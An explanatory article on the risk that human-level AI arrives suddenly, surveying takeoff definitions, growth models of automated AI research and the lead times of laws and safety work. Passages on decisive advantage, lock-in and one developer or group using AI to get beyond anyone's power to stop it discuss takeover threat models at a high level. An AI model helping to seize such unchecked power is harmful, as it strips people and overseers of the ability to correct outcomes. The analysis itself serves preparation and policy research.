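# Sudden arrival of human-level AI and the risk of a badly managed transition

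## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A long-standing worry is that if it came quickly and few people expected it, governments, companies and the public would have too little time to prepare, and might make serious mistakes just as humans stopped being the most capable agents on Earth. This worry combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that arrival would be fast, that it would be a surprise, and that speed or surprise would make the outcome worse.

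The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made an early statement of the claim in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that "the precipitating event will likely be unexpected", perhaps even by the researchers involved, whom he imagined protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He predicted that automation would first take over higher and higher-level jobs and that the idea of greater-than-human intelligence would become commonplace, but that the event might still be a great surprise. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He could describe what would follow a month or two later, or a day or two later, only by analogy with the rise of humankind among the animals.

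Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, sorted possible transitions by speed. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff. He compared a hard takeoff to a natural disaster, with the kind of warning that an avalanche or an earthquake gives, and thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning. It might begin with an innocent experiment, a marketing coup or the climax of an arms race. The talk survives as a set of slides, which give the 100-hour figure without deriving it.

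Both scenarios rest on an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

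### Human-level AI, superintelligence and human dominance

Some definitions of human-level AI are based on abilities and others on performance. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes machines with common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also point out that experts give dates decades apart depending on which definition a survey uses. Two people can therefore disagree about whether human-level AI arrived suddenly because they define it differently.

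Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom compares AI progress to a train that is unlikely to stop at "Humanville Station". The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence may be small. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's fourth chapter, pointed out that a machine might already exceed people in everything except the quality of its reasoning. Once its reasoning matched a human's, the machine as a whole would be well past human level. This is plausible because computers already calculate and recall far faster than people do, and AI counts as "human-level" only when its weakest ability reaches the human standard.

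Human dominance is the present state, in which human decisions determine what happens on Earth because no other agent is as capable. Vinge wrote of "the passing of humankind from center stage", and argued that the kind of machine Good described would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The end of human dominance need not be a disaster, but it would change who can correct a mistake, and the argument about preparation depends heavily on that change.

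### Four meanings of "sudden"

The word "sudden" covers four different things. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”*, a post on an online forum, separates three of them:

- A jump off the trend, or discontinuity, is a sharp break with the earlier curve. Its size is the number of years of past progress gained at once.
- A steep rate of progress is a matter of slope, with or without a break.
- A short calendar time means few months or years on the clock, whatever the earlier trend was.

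Surprise is the fourth, and it depends on the observer. A researcher inside a laboratory may expect what a minister does not.

A jump that lifts AI from far below human ability to somewhat below it may still leave human-level AI decades away. Progress can also be fast without any jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows a single accelerating pattern, and "discontinuous" for a switch to a new pattern.

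Faster progress is not necessarily more surprising. According to *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”*, a jump might itself serve as an alarm, though perhaps too late to be useful, and very steep progress might alert people because the world around them would be visibly chaotic. Slow, continuous progress could have the opposite effect, because people would get used to each change and might not notice how far AI had come. The post offers no data for these predictions about people's reactions, but they are enough to show that the claim that progress will be fast and the claim that it will be unexpected need separate evidence.

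Computer chess improved smoothly, but people were still startled when a program beat the world champion. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results against one another. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by the research group AI Impacts, follows the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rise in close to a straight line. The study found no jump as large as ten years of earlier progress. A notable jump in 2008 equalled four years of progress and seems to have come partly from new hardware. In 1997, in the middle of this climb, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The press covered the match heavily, and Kasparov, who had already played an earlier version of the machine, suggested that human players had intervened in the second game.

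Part of the explanation is that a gradual rise in rating can produce an abrupt change in match results. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent of the available points, and a player rated 400 points above can expect about 91 percent, so a steady climb through that range turns near-certain defeat into near-certain victory. People were also watching different milestones. Machines had entered the range of human playing strength by 1957 at the latest, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, and the best machine rating passed the best human rating only in 2006, nine years after the match. The Swedish list covers programs on standard hardware, so it does not measure Deep Blue, but it does show that the field around Deep Blue was advancing steadily.

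### How writers measure a takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's book classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of several weeks falls between his classes. Duration matters because it limits which responses are feasible. For example, a legislature can act within a decade but not within an afternoon. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though nobody could rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* doubts the chapter's argument for this conclusion and calls it one of the most controversial in the book.

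Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different measure in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked this rule against estimates of past world output and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Growth probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The figures for such remote periods are sparse, but if they are roughly right, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years.

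| Source | Quantity measured | Slower case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Length of the whole transition | Soft: years | Hard: perhaps under 100 hours |
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Slow: decades or centuries; moderate: months or years | Fast: minutes to days |
| Christiano | Growth of world output | Slow: a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | Fast: a one-year doubling comes first |

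Christiano and Bostrom use "slow" to mean different things. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later model of the process, notes that a "slow takeoff" can be fast. The two also measure different periods, since Christiano's test concerns AI's effect on the economy as AI improves, while Bostrom measures from the point when AI reaches human level.

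World output may be a poor measure of how gradual AI progress is. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI progress could be gradual as technology but abrupt in the economic statistics, because it is hard to draw a plausible curve on which AI shows up in output well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply to the post gives a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year and, for simplicity, human output stays at 100 units. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400.

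This case is close to Christiano's boundary. In the same model, four years before that year began, AI output was 100/81, or about 1.2 units, and total output was about 101. Total output grew by roughly 98 percent over those four years, just short of a doubling. If AI output instead multiplies by 2.5 each year, total output nearly triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff is slow. If it multiplies by 4, total output rises by only half in those four years, and the takeoff is fast. In the tripling case, annual economic growth would be about 2, 7, 20, 50 and then 100 percent. The first year would look ordinary to someone watching only economic growth, even though AI output tripled every year.

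Christiano gave the faster case about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### The argument as four premises

Three more terms make the argument precise. Warning time is the time between decision-makers recognising that human-level AI is near and its arrival. The response window is the time between arrival and the point after which nobody can change important outcomes. Lead time is how long a given preparation, such as a law or a safety method, takes to complete. The argument then has four premises:

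1. Important preparations have long lead times.
2. Warning time plus the response window may be shorter than those lead times.
3. People who decide without preparation are wrong more often.
4. Some of those errors are permanent.

If all four premises hold, a sudden arrival raises the chance of lasting harm. The size of the increase depends on how large the shortfall is and how often an unprepared decision goes badly wrong. The premises do not include hostile machines, because even an entirely obedient system could do permanent damage if people had not settled who may give it orders.

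Evidence on the first premise comes from how long laws, institutions and technical methods have taken to develop in the past, and from theory about which tasks go faster with more money or staff. Lead times can change, and *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* raises the possibility that AI systems just short of human level could do a great deal of research in little calendar time. That would probably shorten the work on a safety method more than the passage of a law, since a parliament has to debate and vote whatever tools its drafters use.

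The second premise is partly arithmetic. Warning time plus the response window equals the time from recognition to the point of no return. With eighteen months of warning and a one-year window, preparations that take four years and start only at recognition finish eighteen months too late. If leaders recognise human-level AI only after it has arrived, warning time is negative and reduces the time left in the window. Growth models bear mainly on the window, because they describe the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Forecasts and surveys bear on warning time, as does the dispute over whether any event would act as a "fire alarm" for AGI. Leaders could have years to prepare for a fast takeoff if they expected it, but very little time in a slow one that nobody recognised.

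Some credible forecasters, among them leaders of AI laboratories, place AGI one to four years away. If they are right, Sarma and colleagues write in a RAND study, governments would have to radically compress much of their institutional preparation, or events might overtake it. This conclusion depends on the forecasts and does not measure lead times. Sarma and colleagues also suggest a way to handle late recognition. Defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies before they agree on the probabilities, and a government that did the same for AI would start preparing before the warning came.

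The third premise holds only if people under pressure make more mistakes, or worse ones, than prepared people facing the same problem. Crisis exercises and experiments on decisions under time pressure can test this, and the conduct of companies and governments in 2026 offers a less controlled check. Preparation could also mislead people if they train for the wrong event. Sarma and colleagues think this danger is smaller than it sounds because, they argue, plans for harder scenarios often produce tools that also work in easier ones.

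The fourth premise has the least direct evidence, because humans have never shared the planet with a more capable agent. The case for it rests on arguments about lock-in (a state of affairs that becomes permanent or nearly so) and decisive advantage (a lead large enough for one group, state or AI system to impose its will on all others). Whether anyone gains such a lead depends partly on how fast AI progresses. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* argues that a jump at or just before human level would presumably let one developer get beyond anyone's power to stop it. Continuous but quick progress might allow the same, since a company or government can keep a secret for at least a few months. If progress were continuous and drawn out, rivals would probably have systems nearly as powerful and could use them to stop the leader.

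## Growth models: how fast AI could pass beyond human level

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of AI research. That research produces better systems, which do more of the work or do it faster. But researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more effort than the last. Growth models compare the strength of these two effects.

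Most of the recent models hold computing hardware fixed and estimate the effect of better software alone. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. "Software" here means everything except the machines: training methods, data, model design and the programs around the model. When software efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work.

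### The threshold at r = 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reduces the comparison to a single number, r. It measures how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research to date) doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, researchers must quadruple the total to double efficiency.

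Suppose AI systems have taken over all the research. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and slows if r is below 1.

The table shows a worked example of this in which hardware is fixed and the first doubling takes four months. All times are in months.

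| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | about 11 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 | about 29 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. If a safety method takes 18 months to get ready and work on it starts the day the loop closes, it would be ready before the fifth doubling at r = 1 or r = 0.8, but about seven months after it at r = 2.

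Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson give a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings, including the first, produce a gain of about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the yearly improvement in today's best AI systems from software, hardware and spending combined, but here the systems improving could already do all of AI research. In the short run, the length of the first doubling therefore matters as much as r. That length depends on how many AI researchers the available computers can run.

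Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many human researchers AI running on OpenAI's computers could equal. The paper's 22 authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. AI models used about 500,000 tokens on average for research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ. A tenfold margin either way gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

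The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but it might cost far more at first. Eth and Davidson note that if a system needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later efficiency gains would lower the cost, but the loop would start slowly.

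### Published estimates of r

Nobody can observe fully automated AI research yet, so the estimates come from human research. Analysts compare the growth in software efficiency in a given field with the growth in research effort, which they usually approximate by counting researchers. Eth and Davidson collected the results below. All but the last come from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
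|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the weakest. It comes from dividing a median improvement of 28 percent a year across many kinds of algorithm by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise treating it with especially great caution.

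They then adjusted for improvements made after a model's main training and for entirely new abilities, both of which efficiency data mostly leave out. Each might raise r by up to a factor of two, which brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the historical gains came while computing power was growing, and some may have depended on that growth, so they cut the range to between about 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. They concluded that a software-only explosion was fairly likely but that nobody could be confident either way. Because the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

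Chan and colleagues used newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates to calculate how long a tenfold acceleration would take. Their model defines r as λ divided by β, where λ measures how research output responds to the number of researchers working at the same time and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

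The value of λ is questionable. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, but in the standard economic model, λ is 1 or less because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ set to 1 and the same r, the calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17. Changing this one uncertain parameter therefore adds six months, though the result is still short compared with the time many laws take.

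Other errors could be larger. Chan and colleagues note that rising computing power may have produced gains that the estimates attribute to researchers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Omitting improvements made after the main training would make them too low. The number of people publishing papers in a field is also a poor measure of the work behind its progress. Economists have checked models of this type against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

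The models also don't directly measure the growth in intelligence that people fear, because doubling efficiency gives twice as many AI workers of the same quality. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he says such models describe a "labour explosion" rather than a growth in intelligence. He treats them as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. The number of doublings between human-level AI and superintelligence is unknown, so r alone does not determine how long a takeoff would last.

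### Money, chips and the time each round takes

Software is not the only route by which AI can speed up its own progress. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analysed such combinations in a 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for AI progress to accelerate. Its model includes everything that builds up over time: algorithms, data, and the computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. A square table shows, for each pair, the percentage by which a 1 percent increase in one raises the rate at which the other builds up. Progress accelerates without outside help if the table's dominant eigenvalue,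 which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than 1.

In the simplified form that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the contributions of the loops add up. Suppose the software loop contributes 0.7, which on its own would let progress fade. If the loops that run through revenue and investment contribute another 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. An r somewhat below 1 therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion. It would probably make one slower, because investment and construction take time, and a slower explosion would give governments more time to respond.

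Ord's paper concerns the time each round of improvement takes. At r = 2 in the worked example, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into less than 14 months. Nobody expects infinite progress, but a curve that approaches a vertical line suggests an extremely abrupt event. Ord argues that the shape is partly an artefact of treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, with researchers designing a change, training or modifying a system, and putting it to work. He calls the time each step takes the generation time.

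With a fixed generation time, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, because only a finite number of generations fit in before it and each adds a finite amount, however large. Capability can become infinite by some date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations are complete.

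Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink indefinitely. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the program that manages its own work, but this changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so the gains would soon run out. A better method for the main phase of training takes months, and a new technology for printing chips takes decades. He sketches a takeoff in which growth speeds up as AI replaces human researchers, settles at a constant but much faster rate when the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally levels off.

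This makes the most extreme takeoff scenarios less plausible, including Vinge's transition in under 100 hours. It is much less reassuring about preparation. Even if automation only made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord says this could be dangerous.

### Whether the loop sustains itself in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI development is to self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many tests.

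In their calculation, algorithmic efficiency and the main inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, which implies a return to research of about 1. Each tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must also roughly triple research effort, so that the next tripling takes no longer than the last. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

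The evidence Cunningham and colleagues found implies a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over roughly the period between the two releases, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold, while 15 percent per point would be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

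The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. With a return of 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, just below the measured 9 percent, and the conclusion would reverse. This substitution is crude, because the estimates of r above include only researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues also include computing power. They expect the 9 percent figure to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and an average over the past year and a half may understate the effect of the newest systems. Chan and colleagues agree that AI had not reached the threshold, but add that recent systems are probably approaching it.

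Much of the evidence on automation comes from the AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI and Google say AI assists with nearly all their technical work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

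These figures show a rapid change in who does the work, but they are a poor guide to how much faster research is going. More code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and heavier spending on AI labour may reflect gains a company hopes to make. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in lines of code merged per engineer per day from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, twice the productivity gain its engineers reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated their gains at 1.4-fold to twofold. People may also misjudge whether AI helps them at all. A 2025 study that measured engineers' productivity, rather than asking them about it, found that AI tools reduced it.

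Results on tests of research ability are similarly uneven. When Anthropic compared human researchers with its models on decisions about what to do next in a project, its Mythos Preview model did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Yet GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model in September, failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days. Few companies publish the figures outsiders would need to judge the loop, above all how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. A company could therefore cross the threshold before anyone outside it knew.

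### What could slow the loop

Automated AI research needs computers both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. A million new AI researchers sharing the same machines might spend most of their time waiting for results.

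Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments run with less computing power, and that small experiments can substitute for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch errors before each run and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear.

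This reply works only if small experiments remain informative as the best systems grow. If experiments must grow in proportion to the systems they are meant to improve, better algorithms do not remove the shortage, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs alike. Chan and colleagues report that, on that assumption, the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an explosion, but they regard the question as unsettled.

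Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by either that power or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. With computing power at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless computing power also increases. Historical measurements show faster progress at large scales, though this may be because researchers looked for methods suited to the increasingly large machines they had.

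Tasks that are hard to automate also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did nine-tenths of research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at the old speed, research would go at most ten times faster. Shifting people to the remaining tasks would raise that limit, and so would automating more of them. The working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found that an explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research proceeds fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

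The same arithmetic can produce a temporary spurt. If a system's running cost comes half from one process and half from another, and AI can improve only one of them, even a perfect improvement can at most double overall efficiency. This early acceleration could look like the start of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, since AI is better at some parts of AI development than at others. Ord similarly warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the feedback loop behaves later.

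Training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to train faster. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for building a more powerful system. Companies can also improve a trained model without starting again. These methods would shorten the delay, but Ord's argument about a minimum generation time still applies.

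Physical experiments are harder to speed up than software experiments. An AI system can test a change to a program and learn from the result within minutes, and progress in mathematics and coding has relied on such quick checks. In biology, useful feedback often has to come from slow, expensive work in the real world. AI might therefore improve quickly in a few fields and slowly in others. Human-level AI must match skilled people in nearly all intellectual work, so rapid progress in a few fields could leave AI well short of that level, and the economy could be slow to absorb even the gains already made. That progress could still produce dangerous abilities early, for instance in attacking computer systems.

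### The case for a jump near human level

A feedback loop makes progress steep but continuous. Some writers expect a jump instead, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines their reasons. It notes that single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare in technology, and considers whether AI is different enough to be an exception.

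One argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on a single key algorithm. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees although little evolutionary time separates them. If one idea made the difference, a researcher who found its equivalent could take AI from weak to human-level in a single step. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple and valuable things without large jumps, and that nobody has given a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple. The comparison with chimpanzees is also doubtful, because evolution was not selecting for skill at science or engineering, and much of human success may come from language and shared knowledge rather than better individual brains.

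Rapid copying is another proposed cause of a sudden jump, since a company that had built one human-level system could run a huge number of copies almost at once. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software, and that new software does not usually cause a jump because many copies of something slightly worse are already running on the same machines, as when a new audio player replaces an old one. Copying would magnify a jump that had some other cause, but would not create one.

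The reply is weaker if AI lacks one indispensable skill until late in its development. In the example where people must do a tenth of the research, millions of AI workers cannot speed it up more than tenfold. A system that could do the last tenth would remove that limit, and its copies would suddenly speed up research much more. That system might be only slightly better than its predecessor on most tests. If AI instead takes over the last tasks one at a time, the limit rises in stages.

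According to the argument from uneven skills, AI counts as human-level only once its weakest ability reaches that standard, and by then its other abilities may be far better than a person's. A self-driving car good enough for all conditions might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. New technology also usually takes over parts of a job before it replaces the worker. AI research in 2026 fits this pattern, since AI writes most of the code at Anthropic while people still direct most of the work.

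AI Impacts found none of these arguments persuasive, though it treated the question as open and noted that many thinkers disagree. It was also unconvinced by the feedback loop, because such loops are common and rarely grow strong enough to dominate events, but said it would change its mind if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Eth and Davidson, and Chan and colleagues, have since supplied such models, and many of their central estimates imply very fast growth once AI does all the research. Their margins of error also include values of r at which progress would fade, so the models support treating a fast takeoff as a serious possibility, but not as the expected result.

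## Theory of preparation: why a short warning leaves necessary work undone

Even a very fast takeoff would do much less harm if people had already finished preparing for it. The useful quantity is therefore the shortfall, meaning how late a preparation would be. If work starts when decision-makers recognise that human-level AI is near, then:

shortfall = lead time − (warning time + response window)

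A positive result means the preparation comes too late by that amount.

Nobody knows the warning time or the window in advance, and planning around averages can mislead. Suppose a task takes 36 months and the time available is equally likely to be 12 months or 60. The average is 36 months, so the task looks just feasible, but half the time it finishes two years late. The two spare years in the longer case can't be used in the shorter one. To have the safeguard ready in both cases, a planner would have to start two years before the warning came.

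Preparations also depend on one another. A regulator cannot enforce a safety test that nobody has devised. Suppose researchers need 18 months to devise one, a parliament needs 12 months to make it compulsory, and the regulator then needs 12 months to hire and train inspectors. Done in sequence, these steps take 42 months. Some steps could overlap, but lawmakers would then vote before seeing the test.

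### Why money and staff do not remove the shortfall

With 12 months available, this sequence would finish 30 months late. Doubling the number of researchers would at best halve the first step and bring the total down to 33 months. It would probably save less, because researchers must see the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and they cannot study how a system fails until someone has built it. Extra safety researchers may also duplicate one another's work, as researchers do in other areas of AI.

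Laws and treaties take time because they need consent. A state with more diplomats still has to persuade other states whose interests differ from its own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from Forethought, argues that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate and that even superintelligence might not shorten the process dramatically. The paper also argues that fixed schedules can cause delay. In 2020 the American medicines regulator held a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. One possible reason was a rule requiring it to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

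Delays like this often have a purpose. Notice periods allow outsiders to object, and votes stop a government from acting without support. A state can shorten them in an emergency, but it loses some protection against its own mistakes.

Institutions also learn by making errors and observing the results. If the side effects of a rule take two years to appear, an agency can use those results to correct the rule about five times in a decade, but not once in 12 months, however large its budget. Leaders need time to learn too. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that political terms usually last years, and that replacing a chief executive or an official can take months or more. So the leaders in place when human-level AI arrives will probably make the first decisions with the knowledge they already have.

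### A century of events in ten years

To show what fast technological change would do to such institutions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the events of 1925 to 2025 had all happened in the ten years after 1925. People land on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form in less than eight months.

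In this compressed version of history, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Faster technological progress causes difficulty when human thought and conversation don't speed up as much. If every process sped up by the same factor, history would take the same course in less time. In a second version of the thought experiment, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it, so serious errors would become more likely.

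This illustration cannot establish that a century of progress will fit into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it probably will, because they expect the total research effort of AI systems to keep growing far faster than the human effort, which rises by less than 5 percent a year. They argue that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, not that faster progress is worse overall. Their argument would still apply if progress sped up less. If technology moved only three times as fast and institutions did not speed up, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after nine years' worth of technological change.

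### Which problems can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only preparation worth making now. They argue that nothing else will matter if alignment fails, and that aligned AI can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this reasoning. They agree that a large new programme to search for drugs by hand has little lasting value if AI will soon be far better at discovering them. They also see limited value in detailed preparation for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably come late, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

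They would leave a problem to later AI only if it arises after AI capable of handling it exists, and if the best opportunity to deal with it is still open by then.

The risk that a small group seizes power could fail the first test, because AI of intermediate ability might be enough to help the group take control of a government or company. If the group succeeded, it would also control the more powerful systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to undo the damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse list many other problems, ranging from new weapons to the rights of digital minds.

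An agreement to share power could fail the second test. If the United States and China each doubt that they will be first to build superintelligence, each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's later resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them. Both would then have a reason to sign a binding agreement. Once one of them has won, it has much less reason to sign, and superintelligent negotiators could not restore the uncertainty that made the bargain attractive.

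Early norms can also be hard to change later. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the rules states are now forming for autonomous weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty, the last significant international agreement on space, which has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

The argument depends on the order in which abilities appear. If AI became an excellent adviser on government well before it could help anyone seize power, more problems would pass the first test. Nobody can be sure of that order, but people can influence it. Gathering suitable data, or deciding in advance which questions to ask, could make useful advice available sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting it even a few months earlier could be very valuable when progress is so fast.

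### When AI speeds up preparation too

The strongest reply to the shortfall argument is that AI will shorten lead times as well. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research and help society adapt faster. How much this helps depends on the part of the work that AI cannot speed up.

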